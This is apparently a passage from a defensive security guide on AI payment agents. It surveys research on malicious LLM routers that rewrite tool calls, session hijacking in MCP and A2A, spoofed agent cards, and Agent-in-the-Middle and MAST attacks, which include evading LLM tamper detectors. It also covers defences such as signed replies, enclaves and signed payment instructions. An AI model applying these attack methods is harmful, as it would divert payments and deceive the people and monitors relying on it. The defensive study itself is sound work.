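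The researchers also set up weakly protected relays as decoys on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that these drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses and then became part of working router chains. About 13 GB of other people's prompts and replies passed through them, including 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran every tool call without asking anyone. The researchers could have changed a command in any of them, and the users had no way to know that their traffic went through a decoy.

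Agent software doesn't catch such changes. Liu and colleagues built a test proxy called Mine and used it to send altered tool calls to OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code, with 1,000 requests for each kind of attack. None of the four checked whether the call matched what the model had produced. Changed commands arrived in a valid form every time, and changed package names did so 99.6% of the time. These figures measure only delivery, so a permission prompt or sandbox might still have stopped the command from running.

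### Filters on the agent's side

Liu and colleagues then tested three defences that a user can install without help from the router or the model provider.

| Defence | What it does | Result | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gate | Blocks shell commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages | Blocked every changed command and every changed package | 1.0% |
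| Anomaly screening | Scores each tool call for unusual features | Flagged 89.0% of changed commands, 50.0% of changed packages and 50.9% of attacks with a trigger | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | Records each request and reply with a hash | Blocks nothing, but helps an investigation; about 1.26 KB per entry | None, as it makes no decisions |

The researchers generated the attack samples themselves, so the gate's perfect score should be treated with some caution. An attacker who knows the gate's rules can choose a change that complies with them, and in a simple test of this kind every attack got through. Anomaly screening, at a 6.7% false-positive rate, would raise about 134 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 2,000 legitimate tool calls. Lowering that rate to 1% cut detection of changed commands to 43.5% and detection of changed packages to almost zero.

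In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues followed altered tool calls through to execution. They wrote 400 malicious calls and inserted them into recorded sessions of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The crudest method replaced the model's reply, and the subtlest regenerated the whole reply around the malicious call. With their built-in settings, the agents blocked none of the malicious calls.

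This held even for settings that sound restrictive. Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to be read-only, but Fu and colleagues found that it relies on an instruction to the model, so a tool call that the router inserts after the model responds still runs. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but that request also goes through the router. The damage was also hard to notice, because the agent's success rate on its real task fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

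Fu and colleagues added two defences to Claude Code. A list of permitted domains and packages blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious calls, and a separate reviewing model with a direct connection to its provider blocked 39% to 64%. The list did much worse than in the study by Liu and colleagues, probably because many of the new attacks wrote or edited files, and such a list doesn't check the code in them. The experiment used only three programming tasks and ran each combination of task and attack once, so the exact percentages may not apply to other work. The finding that built-in reviews fail when they share the router should still apply, because the review request passes through that same router.

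A payment agent can use a much stricter gate than a coding agent, because a coding agent legitimately runs thousands of different commands, while a company pays a limited number of suppliers whose IBANs it already holds. Ordinary program code can compare the IBAN in each `create_payment` call with the stored one and stop the payment if they differ. This catches a router operator who swaps in a different account, but the operator could still raise the amount or first alter a call that updates the supplier's record, so the gate has to check amounts and record updates too. The model shouldn't do the comparison, because its answer would come back through the router, where the operator could change it.

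### Replies signed by the model provider

A filter judges whether a tool call looks acceptable, but it can't establish that the model produced it. A digital signature from the model provider could. Luo and colleagues built a working version called sign-c. A gateway placed in front of the model signs a short record for each reply:

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here s is the session, t is the turn within it, q is the agent's request, c is the part of the reply that determines the agent's action, and H is a hash function. A small program next to the agent computes the same record from what it sent and received. If the records differ or the signature is invalid, it discards the tool call.

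The function κ puts messages into a standard form before hashing, because routers often reorder fields or change spacing for harmless reasons. For a reply, κ keeps the model's reason for stopping and the tool calls in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments. The hash therefore changes if a router alters the IBAN, but not if it only reorders the fields. Including s and t prevents a router from reusing a signed reply from an earlier turn.

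A router could also strip the signature so that the provider appears not to sign its replies. To detect this, the agent's side needs to know beforehand that the provider signs and which public key it uses, and it must get this information through a channel the router doesn't control. The router can then only forward the genuine reply or cause a visible failure.

In the AgentDojo banking tasks, sign-c reduced the attack's success rate from 81.2% to zero. It rejected none of 694 legitimate replies and added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, while the model took almost 18 seconds. Luo and colleagues didn't test replies that a router reassembles from a stream or translates between providers' formats. Both are common, so a live system might reject some legitimate replies.

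A signed reply can still contain the wrong IBAN if the router altered the invoice on its way to the model. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign the model's name, the tool call, the reason for stopping and a nonce from the client. Their proposal doesn't cover the request, so the signature wouldn't reveal the altered invoice. Sign-c also signs requests, which makes it a better basis, but Luo and colleagues say it doesn't authenticate free-form prose. Invoices usually reach the model as text, so a payment agent would need a version that explicitly covers that text. Sign-c also has an optional encryption layer that hides the invoice from the router.

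Some routers change requests on purpose, for example by adding hidden instructions for the model. *VeriRouter*, from October 2026, has the router prove that it chose an eligible model and made only changes that an independent auditor had approved. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The provider also signs the reply, which takes 3.84 milliseconds. The whole system adds 4.08 seconds per turn if the router chooses a model each time, or 0.11 seconds if it keeps the same one throughout a conversation.

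No major provider appears to sign its tool calls as of December 2026. Liu and colleagues found none that did in April, and in October Yao and colleagues still had to assume that providers would cooperate. Flores (2026) writes in *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register*, a draft submitted to the internet standards process in August, that model replies arrive with nothing to establish which model produced them. There is at least one small exception, EigenLabs' EigenAI service, where every reply carries a signature over the model's name, the prompt and the output, according to the company's *Verify Signature*. Signing takes only a few milliseconds of computation, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle for the larger companies.

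LiteLLM's *MCP Zero Trust Auth (JWT Signer)* explains how the open-source router can sign the tool calls it sends to MCP servers. The signature shows the server that a call came through LiteLLM, but it will still be valid if LiteLLM or something before it has changed the IBAN. The feature could easily be mistaken for protection against such changes.

### Routers in attested hardware

A company doesn't have to wait for model providers if its router's operator is willing to run the sensitive part in an enclave, an area of a computer that the processor isolates even from the machine's owner. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (June 2026) presents AEGIS, a router that works this way.

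The operator publishes the source code, and the client builds the program from it and records a hash of the result. When a session starts, in a step called attestation, the enclave hardware signs a statement containing a hash of the program it is running, a nonce from the client and a hash of the certificate for this TLS connection. The client's software compares the statement with its own record and sends the invoice only if everything matches. The enclave then forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list and returns the reply unchanged. The operator can still handle accounts and billing, but never sees the invoice or the tool call in plain text.

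This protects the IBAN in both directions, which a signature on the reply alone does not. In tests, attacks that changed commands or packages, made triggered changes, or stole secrets all succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. AEGIS added about 6 milliseconds to a small request and 52 milliseconds to one of 1 MB, roughly the size of a scanned invoice. Because AEGIS passes messages on unchanged, it can't translate between providers' formats, which is one reason people use routers.

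Attestation proves which program is running but not that it is harmless, so someone has to read the code. AEGIS keeps the trusted part to 851 lines to make this practical. When its developers planted ten faults, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which can sometimes be enough to reconstruct parts of a streamed reply. The design also relies on the hardware maker and on public certificate authorities. If the next stop is an ordinary router rather than the model provider, that router receives the plain text. A provider's signature would remain valid through such a chain, so the two remedies complement each other.

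### Routers that the company hosts itself

A company that runs its own router doesn't depend on an outside operator, but it still depends on the people who write and distribute the software. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Fu and colleagues report that these versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone who controls a router's code can also rewrite tool calls, though the reported damage in this case was theft of secrets.

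Liu and colleagues attribute the incident to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package because it has the same name as a private one. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* instead traces it to a publishing token that the attackers stole through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. The stolen token seems the better explanation, since the malicious versions appeared under LiteLLM's own public name.

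A later flaw, CVE-2026-84377, let any user with a login to LiteLLM make the router send its model provider keys to a server of the user's choice. A company that gave each department its own restricted LiteLLM key had in effect given them all the provider keys too. The developers released fixes in August 2026, and versions from 1.97.0 onwards are outside the affected range. A stolen key still works after the upgrade, so a company that let people it doesn't fully trust use an affected version should replace its provider keys and search the logs for connections to unfamiliar servers.

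A flaw that lets an outsider alter the model's replies endangers invoice 4417 more than one that leaks keys. In June, Antipov's *Худший кошмар параноика стал реальностью* (2026) reported a LiteLLM flaw that let an attacker replace the model's answers with their own code. Installing updates promptly also matters. Palmer's *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (2026) covered two more LiteLLM flaws in October, and a fix for one of them, CVE-2026-59823, had been available since April. Attackers also use AI agents to scan the internet for self-hosted routers that hold keys, according to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026).

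### Choosing a route to the model

The company can work down this list and stop at the first option that it can actually carry out.

1. Connect directly to the model provider. An agent that pays invoices needs one good model and perhaps a second as a backup, so the main benefits of a router count for little. The company should check the base URL in the agent's settings, and have the firewall block connections to any other model service so that nobody can add a router unnoticed.
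2. Vet the router if a direct connection isn't possible. The operator should be an identifiable company that will sign a contract and name every service to which it forwards requests. The company can then restrict its traffic to the providers it has approved. If the operator offers an attested router, the agent's side has to check the attestation before it sends anything. A trial period isn't enough, given the router that waited for 50 requests.
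3. Self-host if several teams need a shared router and someone has time to maintain it. The payment agent should have its own instance, off the public internet, with its own provider key. The maintainers should install exact versions that they have checked, and apply security fixes within days.
4. Isolate the agent if it has to use a router that the company can't vet. It can read invoices and propose payments, but it shouldn't hold bank credentials or be able to release money. A separate program, or a person, compares each proposal with the original invoice and the stored supplier record. If that program uses a model, it needs a direct connection to the provider.

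## Protecting sessions and messages between agents

A payment agent contacts its payment server and other companies' agents many times a day, often over a new connection. Because TLS normally identifies only the server, the agent logs in once and attaches a credential to every later request. The credential can be a session identifier, which points to a record on the server, or an access token, which an authorization server issues after the login. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. An attacker who obtains one can order payments over a properly encrypted connection, and the server will record them as the company's.

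### How attackers take over a session

An attacker can try to guess the identifier. This is hopeless if the server picks a random 128-bit number, because trying every value at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. But oatpp-mcp, a C++ implementation of MCP, used the memory address of each session's data as the session identifier, a flaw that the security firm JFrog described in October 2025 (CVE-2025-6515). Computers reuse memory addresses, so an attacker could open and close many sessions, note the identifiers and wait for the server to give one of them to a real client. If the attacker then sent requests with that identifier, the server delivered the responses to the real client, which accepted them as responses to its own requests. In a payment system, such a response could be a supplier record with the attacker's IBAN.

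*Atlas survey* (2026) reports that MCP's older guidance advised servers to choose unpredictable session identifiers, tie each one to a user, and verify every request instead of treating the identifier as a login.

Bearer tokens are normally too long to guess, so attackers steal them from log files, crash reports or configuration files. A stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) found that a version of MCP from before July 2026 did not require servers to revoke credentials when a session closed. Short token lifetimes help, but an attacker can still send a payment with a token that lasts ten minutes.

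An attacker can sometimes get a token issued without stealing anything. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance calls this the confused deputy problem. It affects MCP servers that act as a proxy for another service, such as an accounting package. The proxy uses one fixed identity with the accounting package for all its clients. When a user approves that identity, their browser stores a cookie recording the approval. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gets the user to click a link. The accounting package finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and the attacker receives a code that can be exchanged for a token. The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates the automatic registration that makes this easy. A proxy that still offers it should ask the user to approve each new client.

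In a mid-session redirect, the agent begins with the genuine server, and then a changed DNS record or an HTTP redirect sends its next request elsewhere. Aviv and colleagues list this as a threat to AP2 because the protocol doesn't tie an MCP server's identity to the session. The certificate check may still pass, since the attacker's server can have a valid certificate for its own name. The agent then sends the attacker the details of invoice 4417, and possibly a bearer token that the attacker can use at the real server. The company's client program should fix the server's name at the start of a session and refuse redirects to any other host.

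### What the current MCP version requires

MCP's July 2026 version has no protocol-level session identifier, so the oatpp-mcp attack has no target on a server that follows it. The version also drops the opening handshake, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), and every request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities. The previous version required the handshake but left the session identifier up to each server, according to *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026). The company therefore has to find out which version its payment server runs.

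Akamai says the new version ends session hijacking at the protocol level, but warns that developers must now protect stored data themselves. The handles that replace session identifiers pass through the model, so an attacker may be able to obtain one through prompt injection as well as through the network. Backslash Security points out that nothing in the protocol ties a handle to a user. The server can prevent misuse by looking up each handle only among the authenticated caller's records. If someone else presents the handle for the company's laptop order, the search finds nothing.

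Under the current security requirements from Model Context Protocol (2026), a server must still check that each token was meant for it, and the client must name that server in a `resource` parameter when requesting the token. These rules stop a malicious weather server from using the agent's token at the payment server. They don't stop a thief who copies a payment token from using it at the payment server, because the token was meant for that server.

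A2A still has long conversations, which it tracks with a context identifier. *A2ABreak* turned version 1.0.0 of the specification into a model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for attacks that an agent could carry out while obeying every rule. It found that the specification doesn't tie a context to the client that opened it. Another client of the laptop seller could log in under its own identity, add a task to the company's conversation, such as a new delivery address, and read what had accumulated there. Turning on all the specification's optional protections doesn't prevent this. The researchers reported the flaw to A2A's technical committee, which is working with them on a fix. They analysed the specification and not live agents, so a careful seller may already have added the missing ownership check.

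### Tokens that work only with a private key

A sender-constrained token is useless without a private key that stays with the agent's program. One way to make such tokens is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an internet standard from 2023. It works like this:

1. The agent's program creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It asks the authorization server for a token and sends along a proof, a small signed message that contains the public key. The authorization server checks the signature and puts a hash of the public key in the token.
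3. For every call to the payment server, the program signs a new proof. This contains the HTTP method, the server's address, the time, a hash of the token and an identifier that the program uses only once.
4. The payment server checks the token as usual, then checks the proof's signature against the public key in the proof. The hash of that key has to match the one in the token.
5. The server also checks that the method, address and token hash are right, that the proof is recent, and that it hasn't seen the proof's identifier before. It can demand that the next proof include a nonce of its choosing, so that an attacker who briefly gains access to the key can't prepare proofs for later.

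A thief who finds the token in a log file can't sign a new proof, and the server rejects a used one as long as it remembers which proofs it has seen. According to Model Context Protocol, a server that follows the new version of MCP can run on many machines behind an ordinary load balancer. Those machines must share a record of used proofs, or an attacker could use the same proof once on each.

DPoP also doesn't sign the request body, which contains the IBAN. MCP makes this more serious because a client sends all its tool calls to the same address with the same method. A proof that the agent made for a balance enquiry is therefore also valid for a `create_payment` call. An attacker who controls a gateway that decrypts the traffic can hold back the enquiry and attach its token and proof to a payment. Preventing this requires a signature over the instruction itself.

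Certificate-bound tokens use mutual TLS instead of separate proofs. The agent presents its certificate when it requests a token, and the authorization server puts a hash of the certificate in the token. The agent then has to use the same certificate when it connects to the payment server, which checks the certificate against the hash. The TLS handshake proves that the agent holds the private key, so the agent doesn't have to sign each request separately. Renewing the certificate makes existing tokens unusable, so the agent has to request new ones.

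| What the attacker has | Bearer token | DPoP token | Certificate-bound token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of the token | Can make payments until it expires | Can't use it | Can't use it |
| The token and a used proof | Can make payments until the token expires | Can reuse the proof briefly if the server keeps no record | There is no separate proof to copy |
| Control of a gateway that decrypts requests | Can change requests and add new ones | Can change each request that passes through | Can do both if the server relies on the gateway to check certificates; otherwise the connection fails |
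| The token and the private key | Can make payments | Can make payments | Can make payments |

The last row is a good reason to keep the key away from the model. An agent with a command line can read a key file, and prompt injection might get it to send the file to an attacker. A separate program or a hardware module can hold the key and sign on request. An attacker who takes over the agent can still ask for signatures, but only until the company shuts the machine down.

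### Agent cards and how a lookup goes wrong

Before the company's agent can order laptops, it has to find the seller's agent. It fetches the agent card, a file called `agent-card.json`, from a standard location on the seller's domain, as specification.website's *A2A agent cards* describes. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent framework, notes that the calling agent learns the other agent's address and login requirements only from this card. Anyone who replaces the card can redirect calls to another host or remove a login requirement.

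An attacker can replace the card on the seller's own server, in a registry of agents or in a cached copy. They can also redirect the lookup by changing a DNS record or adding a false certificate authority to the agent's machine. Either way, the company's agent connects to the attacker's address, where the certificate check passes, and asks for a quote. The impostor quotes a believable price for 40 laptops and gives its own IBAN.

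*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that an agent card may carry a signature in A2A 1.0, and that clients should verify it if it does. Aviv and colleagues overstate the problem by treating cards as unsigned under the specification, but the danger they describe is real because signing is optional. In AG2, the seller has to turn on signing and the buyer has to turn on checking, and neither setting affects the other.

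The seller's software puts the card into a standard form and signs it. The signature names the key and can give an address for fetching it, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. An attacker has two simple ways around this:

- The attacker removes the signature. A client that verifies signatures only when they are present will accept the card, so the company should reject unsigned cards from any seller it intends to pay.
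- The attacker signs the false card with a new key and gives an address for that key. The signature is valid, so the client has to compare the key with a list that the company drew up beforehand.

Even a properly signed card shows only who published it. *A2ABreak* notes that sellers describe their own skills and that A2A has no way to verify these descriptions. For regular suppliers, the company can store the card's key and network address after the first confirmed order. If either changes, the company can call a known number to check, as it does when a supplier changes its bank account.

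Software that compares names loosely can undo these precautions. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this with an attacker who answered the lookup before the real merchant did. The false card pointed to an AP2 extension whose address spelled "protocol" with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. The shopping agent accepted it and silently fell back to AP2 version 0.1, which lacks the replay protection of version 0.2. Every later signature check passed. The client should require an exact match and abandon the purchase if there isn't one.

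### A competitor that calls the wrong tools

A caller with a genuine identity and a valid token can still take actions it isn't authorized to take. Aviv and colleagues showed this on their testbed with an attack they call role confusion. The attack targets the credentials provider, which in AP2 checks the signed payment authorization and issues a payment credential for the purchase. In their scenario, a camera store and its largest competitor sell through the same payments platform. The shopping agents, the merchants' agents and the credentials provider all reach their tools through one shared MCP layer, and the competitor legitimately runs one of the servers on it.

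1. The competitor registers a tool called `checkout.quote_v2`, which closely resembles the real `checkout.quote`.
2. The shopping agent looks for the tool by name on every connected server, so some of its requests for quotes go to the competitor.
3. The competitor returns correct quotes, which gives nobody a reason to look closer. Each request contains live transaction and basket identifiers, the amounts, and the handle that the shopping agent uses with the credentials provider.
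4. The competitor calls the credentials provider's tools with one of the live transaction identifiers. The provider checks only that the call arrived over a legitimate merchant's channel, and so carries out operations that should be closed to merchants.
5. The platform signs all these calls under its own identity, so the log doesn't show that the competitor made them.

Each half of the attack is harmless without the other. The imitation tool only collects information, and a call to the credentials provider achieves little without a live transaction identifier. Sender-constrained tokens wouldn't help, because the competitor uses its own credentials throughout.

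The fix also has two parts. When a session starts, the shopping agent ties each tool name to the one server that may answer it and rejects names that collide. Every tool call then carries a signature covering the caller's identity, its role in AP2 and the transaction identifier. The credentials provider bases its decision on that signature instead of the channel, and its reserved tools also require a token issued to that caller for that transaction. A company that pays through a shared platform can ask the operator which of these checks it makes. If the operator says only that merchants must be registered to connect, the platform may be open to this attack.

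### Do agents notice altered messages?

Cooperating agents often exchange messages through a gateway or message broker that decrypts them. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that A2A lets sellers sign their cards but defines no integrity fields for the messages themselves. If the broker is malicious, the receiving agent would have to detect tampering from the content of the messages.

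*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle, which intercepts only the messages going to one agent in a team. The attacker used another language model to read those messages, assess how well its earlier interference had worked and write new instructions for the targeted agent. The agents ran on GPT-4o and worked on exam questions and programming tasks. The attacker tried to make them either produce a specific wrong result, such as a program with an extra function that scans the user's files, or refuse to do the task.

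The attack produced the specific wrong result the attacker wanted in 40.7% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the task and on how the agents were connected. Making the agents refuse was easier, succeeding in 63.8% to 99.3% of cases. Chains were the most vulnerable because each agent hears only from the one before it. In groups where all the agents could talk to each other, other agents sometimes challenged a changed exam answer. The attack succeeded 43.9% of the time against one such group answering biology questions. When He and colleagues instead intercepted the messages to the last agent to speak, the success rate rose to 95.3%. An invoice that goes from a reading agent to an approving agent to a paying agent travels along a chain, and the paying agent speaks last.

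He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems for writing software. The attack succeeded in at least 75.7% of cases on MetaGPT, whose agents are arranged in a chain. On ChatDev, it succeeded 45.4% to 69.3% of the time through the two agents involved in coding, but never through the two that plan the product, which they attribute to ChatDev's fixed goal and output for each phase. Fixed message formats therefore seem worthwhile, but they don't stop an attacker from putting their own IBAN in the IBAN field.

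The instructions in that attack were often blunt. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, developed a subtler method called MAST. They trained a small model to plan changes over several rounds of conversation and to skip rounds in which interference would look suspicious. Each altered message had to meet set scores for similarity to the original in meaning and style. MAST succeeded in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases against agents running on Llama 3.1 70B. When a separate copy of that model inspected the messages for tampering, MAST scored 67.5% to 82.6% for evading detection, while Agent-in-the-Middle never scored above 48.5%. The success rates probably overstate MAST's effectiveness somewhat, because it chose its own goal for each task, whereas a thief has to get one particular account number through.

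Agent-in-the-Middle attacks can still work against agents using more recent models. In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (October 2026) rebuilt the attack and ran it against agents using Gemma 4 31B. In the AutoGen framework, it succeeded in every programming task, however the agents were connected. In CAMEL, another framework, its success rate on exam questions ranged from 1.4% to 89.8%. A language model acting as a judge stopped nearly all the attacks, but in some set-ups it also blocked up to 44.2% of harmless messages. In a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding the judge used 35 times as many tokens.

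Lun and colleagues propose sending each message over several routes instead. With five routes, three carry the whole message and two carry only its hash, and the receiver accepts the message if at least three of the five hashes agree. In their experiment, this stopped every attack in which the attacker controlled one or two routes, and none in which the attacker controlled three. Both results follow from the three-of-five rule. The experiment ran all five routes over the same provider, so it doesn't show whether a company can find five routes with no hidden provider in common. A company that can manage signing keys gets more protection from signing its messages, which works over a single route.

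Agents are bad at noticing altered messages partly because they don't treat messages from other agents as something to verify. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that asking GPT-4o to rate messages for accuracy, relevance and similar qualities often failed to separate sound messages from faulty ones. Patterns in a model's internal attention (the weights it gives to different parts of its input) separated them much better. But a message with a substituted IBAN is still clear, relevant and well written, so a model can't detect the substitution unless it also has the correct number.

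Ordinary code can do better if it has the right values. Chen and colleagues had one agent extract a user's requirements into a list, which a program signed and later compared with the final decision. The tasks were artificial and used numerical settings instead of bank accounts. When an attacker changed the list on its way between agents, signed lists never led to a decision that broke the requirements. With unsigned lists, the rate of such decisions was 79.2 percentage points higher. Across all the runs with signed lists, the program caught 78.7% of the bad decisions, while a language model doing the same job caught 59.0%. But the method depends on a correct list. A single hostile line added before signing raised the rate of bad decisions from 14.6% to 37.5% with the main model tested, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with another.

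### When the other agent is the attacker

Secure channels and signed messages don't help if the agent at the other end is malicious. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, describes an attack of this kind called agent session smuggling. The victim agent sends a normal request over A2A. Before answering, the malicious agent uses the open session to ask questions or give instructions of its own. It then returns the expected answer, which is all the user sees.

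Unit 42 built two demonstrations, both with a financial assistant that asks a remote research assistant for news. In the first, the research assistant asked a series of innocent-looking follow-up questions, and the financial assistant revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant presented extra steps as part of the request, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user hadn't asked for. Unit 42 gives no success rates and hasn't seen the attack outside its own tests. The attacker must first persuade the victim to connect, which a convincing agent card could achieve.

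According to Unit 42, the most effective defence is a confirmation step that the model can't influence. The agent's program pauses before a payment and asks the user to confirm it through a fixed part of the screen or a separate app. Unit 42 also suggests comparing each instruction from the other agent with the user's original request and ending the session if the instruction strays from it. This would probably catch a share purchase in the middle of a news enquiry. It is less likely to catch a laptop seller's agent that asks for payment to a new account, because that conversation is already about payment.

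The company can also limit what a conversation with an outside agent can trigger. The financial assistant had access to its `buy_stock` tool while it was collecting news, which didn't require it. The company's agent can request quotes in a process without payment tools, then pass only the price, quantity and delivery date to a process that has them. The paying process takes the IBAN and warehouse address from the company's own records.

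Reports from the other agent need similar caution. *PCM* requires evidence from a party other than the agent making the claim. It routes an agent's tool calls through a separate service that signs a record of what happened, and the agents hold no signing keys. If the seller's agent reports that it has shipped 40 laptops, the company's agent would accept the service's signed record of the carrier's reply but not the report itself.

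## Signing the payment instruction

Neither DPoP nor TLS stops a gateway that decrypts the traffic from changing the IBAN. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny) gives such gateways as a reason to sign messages as well as encrypt them. A gateway can compute a new TLS tag for a changed message, but not a new signature, because it doesn't have the company's private key.

### The steps from fields to payment

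1. Fix the fields. The company and the bank agree on what every instruction contains, and the bank refuses any instruction with a missing or extra field.
2. Put the fields in canonical form, a single agreed way of writing them down. The rules settle the order of the fields, the spacing, and how to write amounts and dates.
3. Hash the result.
4. Sign the hash with the company's private key.
5. Send the fields and the signature together, through as many relays as necessary.
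6. Verify. The bank rebuilds the canonical form from the fields it received, hashes it and checks the signature against a public key that it obtained from the company beforehand. It also checks the expiry time and the nonce.
7. Act, using exactly the values that passed the check.

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for connecting agents across organisations, requires a server to finish all its checks before it writes any data.

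Some corporate banking systems, including EBICS, which is common in Germany and France, already accept signed payment orders. If the company's bank doesn't, the payment tool server has to check the signature, and the order is no longer protected by it after that check.

### Invoice 4417 in symbols

Let m be the payment instruction:

m = (payee, IBAN, amount, currency, invoice number, expiry, N)

N is the nonce, a long random value. In canonical form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them, the instruction might look like this:

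```
{"amount":"48200.00","currency":"EUR","expiry":"2026-12-07T12:00:00Z",
"iban":"DE89370400440532013000","invoice":"4417","nonce":"N",
"payee":"Example Supplier GmbH"}
```

(The line breaks are only there to fit the page.) Write κ for the function that produces this form, H for the hash function, sk for the company's private key and pk for its public key. The company computes

h = H(κ(m)) and σ = Sign(sk, h)

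and sends m and σ. The bank receives some fields m′, which a relay may have changed, and computes h′ = H(κ(m′)). It pays only if Verify(pk, h′, σ) succeeds, the expiry time hasn't passed and it hasn't seen N before.

- If a relay changes the IBAN, m′ differs from m, so h′ differs from h and verification fails. The relay would need sk to make a new signature.
- If a relay sends the instruction twice, the signature on the second copy is valid, but the bank finds N in its records and refuses to pay again.
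- If a relay holds the instruction back and delivers it the next day, the signature is valid and N is new, but the expiry time has passed.

The bank has to remember each nonce only until the instruction expires, because it will reject later copies as expired. It should record N only after checking the signature. Otherwise, someone who learned N could send a forged message containing it, and the bank would refuse the real payment.

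A nonce also helps when a broken connection leaves the agent unsure whether a payment went through. The agent can resend the same signed instruction, and a bank that stores results along with nonces can return the first result without paying again. If the agent instead signs an instruction with a new nonce, the bank will treat it as a second payment. A relay could exploit this by holding back the first instruction until the agent gives up and signs another, then delivering both. The company should therefore wait until the first instruction expires before signing a replacement. The signed invoice number is a second safeguard because the bank or the payment server can refuse to pay invoice 4417 twice.

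A company that uses several banks should also include the bank's name in the data it signs. Each bank keeps its own record of nonces, so one bank could otherwise accept an instruction meant for another. *OpenAgenet* includes the recipient in its signed data for this reason.

### When two programs write the same payment differently

Suppose the company's program writes the amount as 48200.00, and a program at the bank reads it as a number and writes it back as 48200.0. The amount is the same, but the hashes differ, so a legitimate payment fails. Either style works if both sides use it. *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* (2026), a small project's draft for signed records of what a user authorised, bans trailing zeros. For JSON, the format of the example above, both sides can adopt an existing set of rules, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, instead of inventing their own.

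Failures like this are also a security problem. Backman and colleagues warn that if signatures keep failing, operators may turn the check off to get the system working again.

The opposite error, accepting a changed payment, is worse. JSON doesn't reliably prevent a field from appearing twice, and programs differ in which copy they use. A relay could add a second `iban` field with the attacker's account number after the company has signed. If the verifying program keeps the first IBAN and the paying program keeps the second, the signature is valid and the money goes to the attacker. The bank can prevent this by rejecting duplicate fields and by passing the verified values to the paying program, so that it never reads the original message.

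HTTP headers have a similar weakness. Backman and colleagues give the example of a header that appears twice, once with the list "value, with, lots" and once with "of, commas". The signature covers the combined list of five words, so it is also valid for a single header containing all five. If the split matters to an application, the application would act differently on two messages with the same valid signature.

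The signature covers only the characters, so the two sides must also agree on what they mean. A German program may read 48.200 as forty-eight thousand two hundred, while an English one may read it as a little over forty-eight.

### A redirected laptop delivery with a valid signature

Suppose the developer of the company's agent has it sign only what seem to be the commercial terms of the laptop order:

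o = (seller, product, quantity, price, currency, expiry, N)

The delivery address a travels in the same message, but outside o. The company sends o, a and σ = Sign(sk, H(κ(o))).

A relay replaces a, the company's warehouse, with a′, a rented garage. The seller computes H(κ(o)) and gets the same hash as the company because o hasn't changed. The signature is valid, the nonce is new and the order is in time. The seller ships 40 laptops to the garage. Its records contain the company's genuine signature, which could make the order harder to dispute.

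The remedy is to include the delivery address in the signed data. The seller must then take the address from that data and ignore any other address in the message. Backman and colleagues advise verifiers to trust only the signed parts of a message, and suggest removing sensitive unsigned parts before processing it. Developers should also look for less obvious fields that can redirect a delivery. If the contact's phone number is unsigned, an attacker can replace it with their own and, when the driver calls, tell the driver to go somewhere else. An attacker can also write a new destination in an unsigned free-text field for delivery notes.

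### HTTP Message Signatures and JSON Web Signature

HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard also known as RFC 9421, signs selected parts of a web request or response. The signer lists the covered components, such as the method, the site's name, the path and individual headers. Both sides write these out in the listed order to form a text called the signature base. For a signed call to the payment server, it could look like this, with capitals standing for real values:

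```
"@method": POST
"@authority": payments.example
"@path": /mcp
"content-digest": sha-256=:BODY_HASH:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest")
  ;created=T1;expires=T2;nonce="N";keyid="KEY"
```

(The last entry is a single line in practice.) The signature base includes the list of covered components, so a relay can't remove an item from the list unnoticed.

The signature covers the body, which contains the IBAN, only through the Content-Digest header, and only if the signer includes that header. Without the digest, a signature on a balance enquiry would also be valid for a payment, as with DPoP. The server also has to hash the body it received and compare the result with the header. Otherwise, a relay can replace the body and leave the old digest in the header, and the signature will still match.

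The bank can also sign its confirmation and include parts of the original request in that signature. This would expose a relay that changes the IBAN and then falsifies the reply. Backman and colleagues recommend that the reply's signature cover all the components that the request's signature covered, not just the signature value. With some signature algorithms, an attacker can construct a key that makes the same signature value valid for a different request. The company could then mistake the bank's confirmation of the attacker's request for confirmation of its own.

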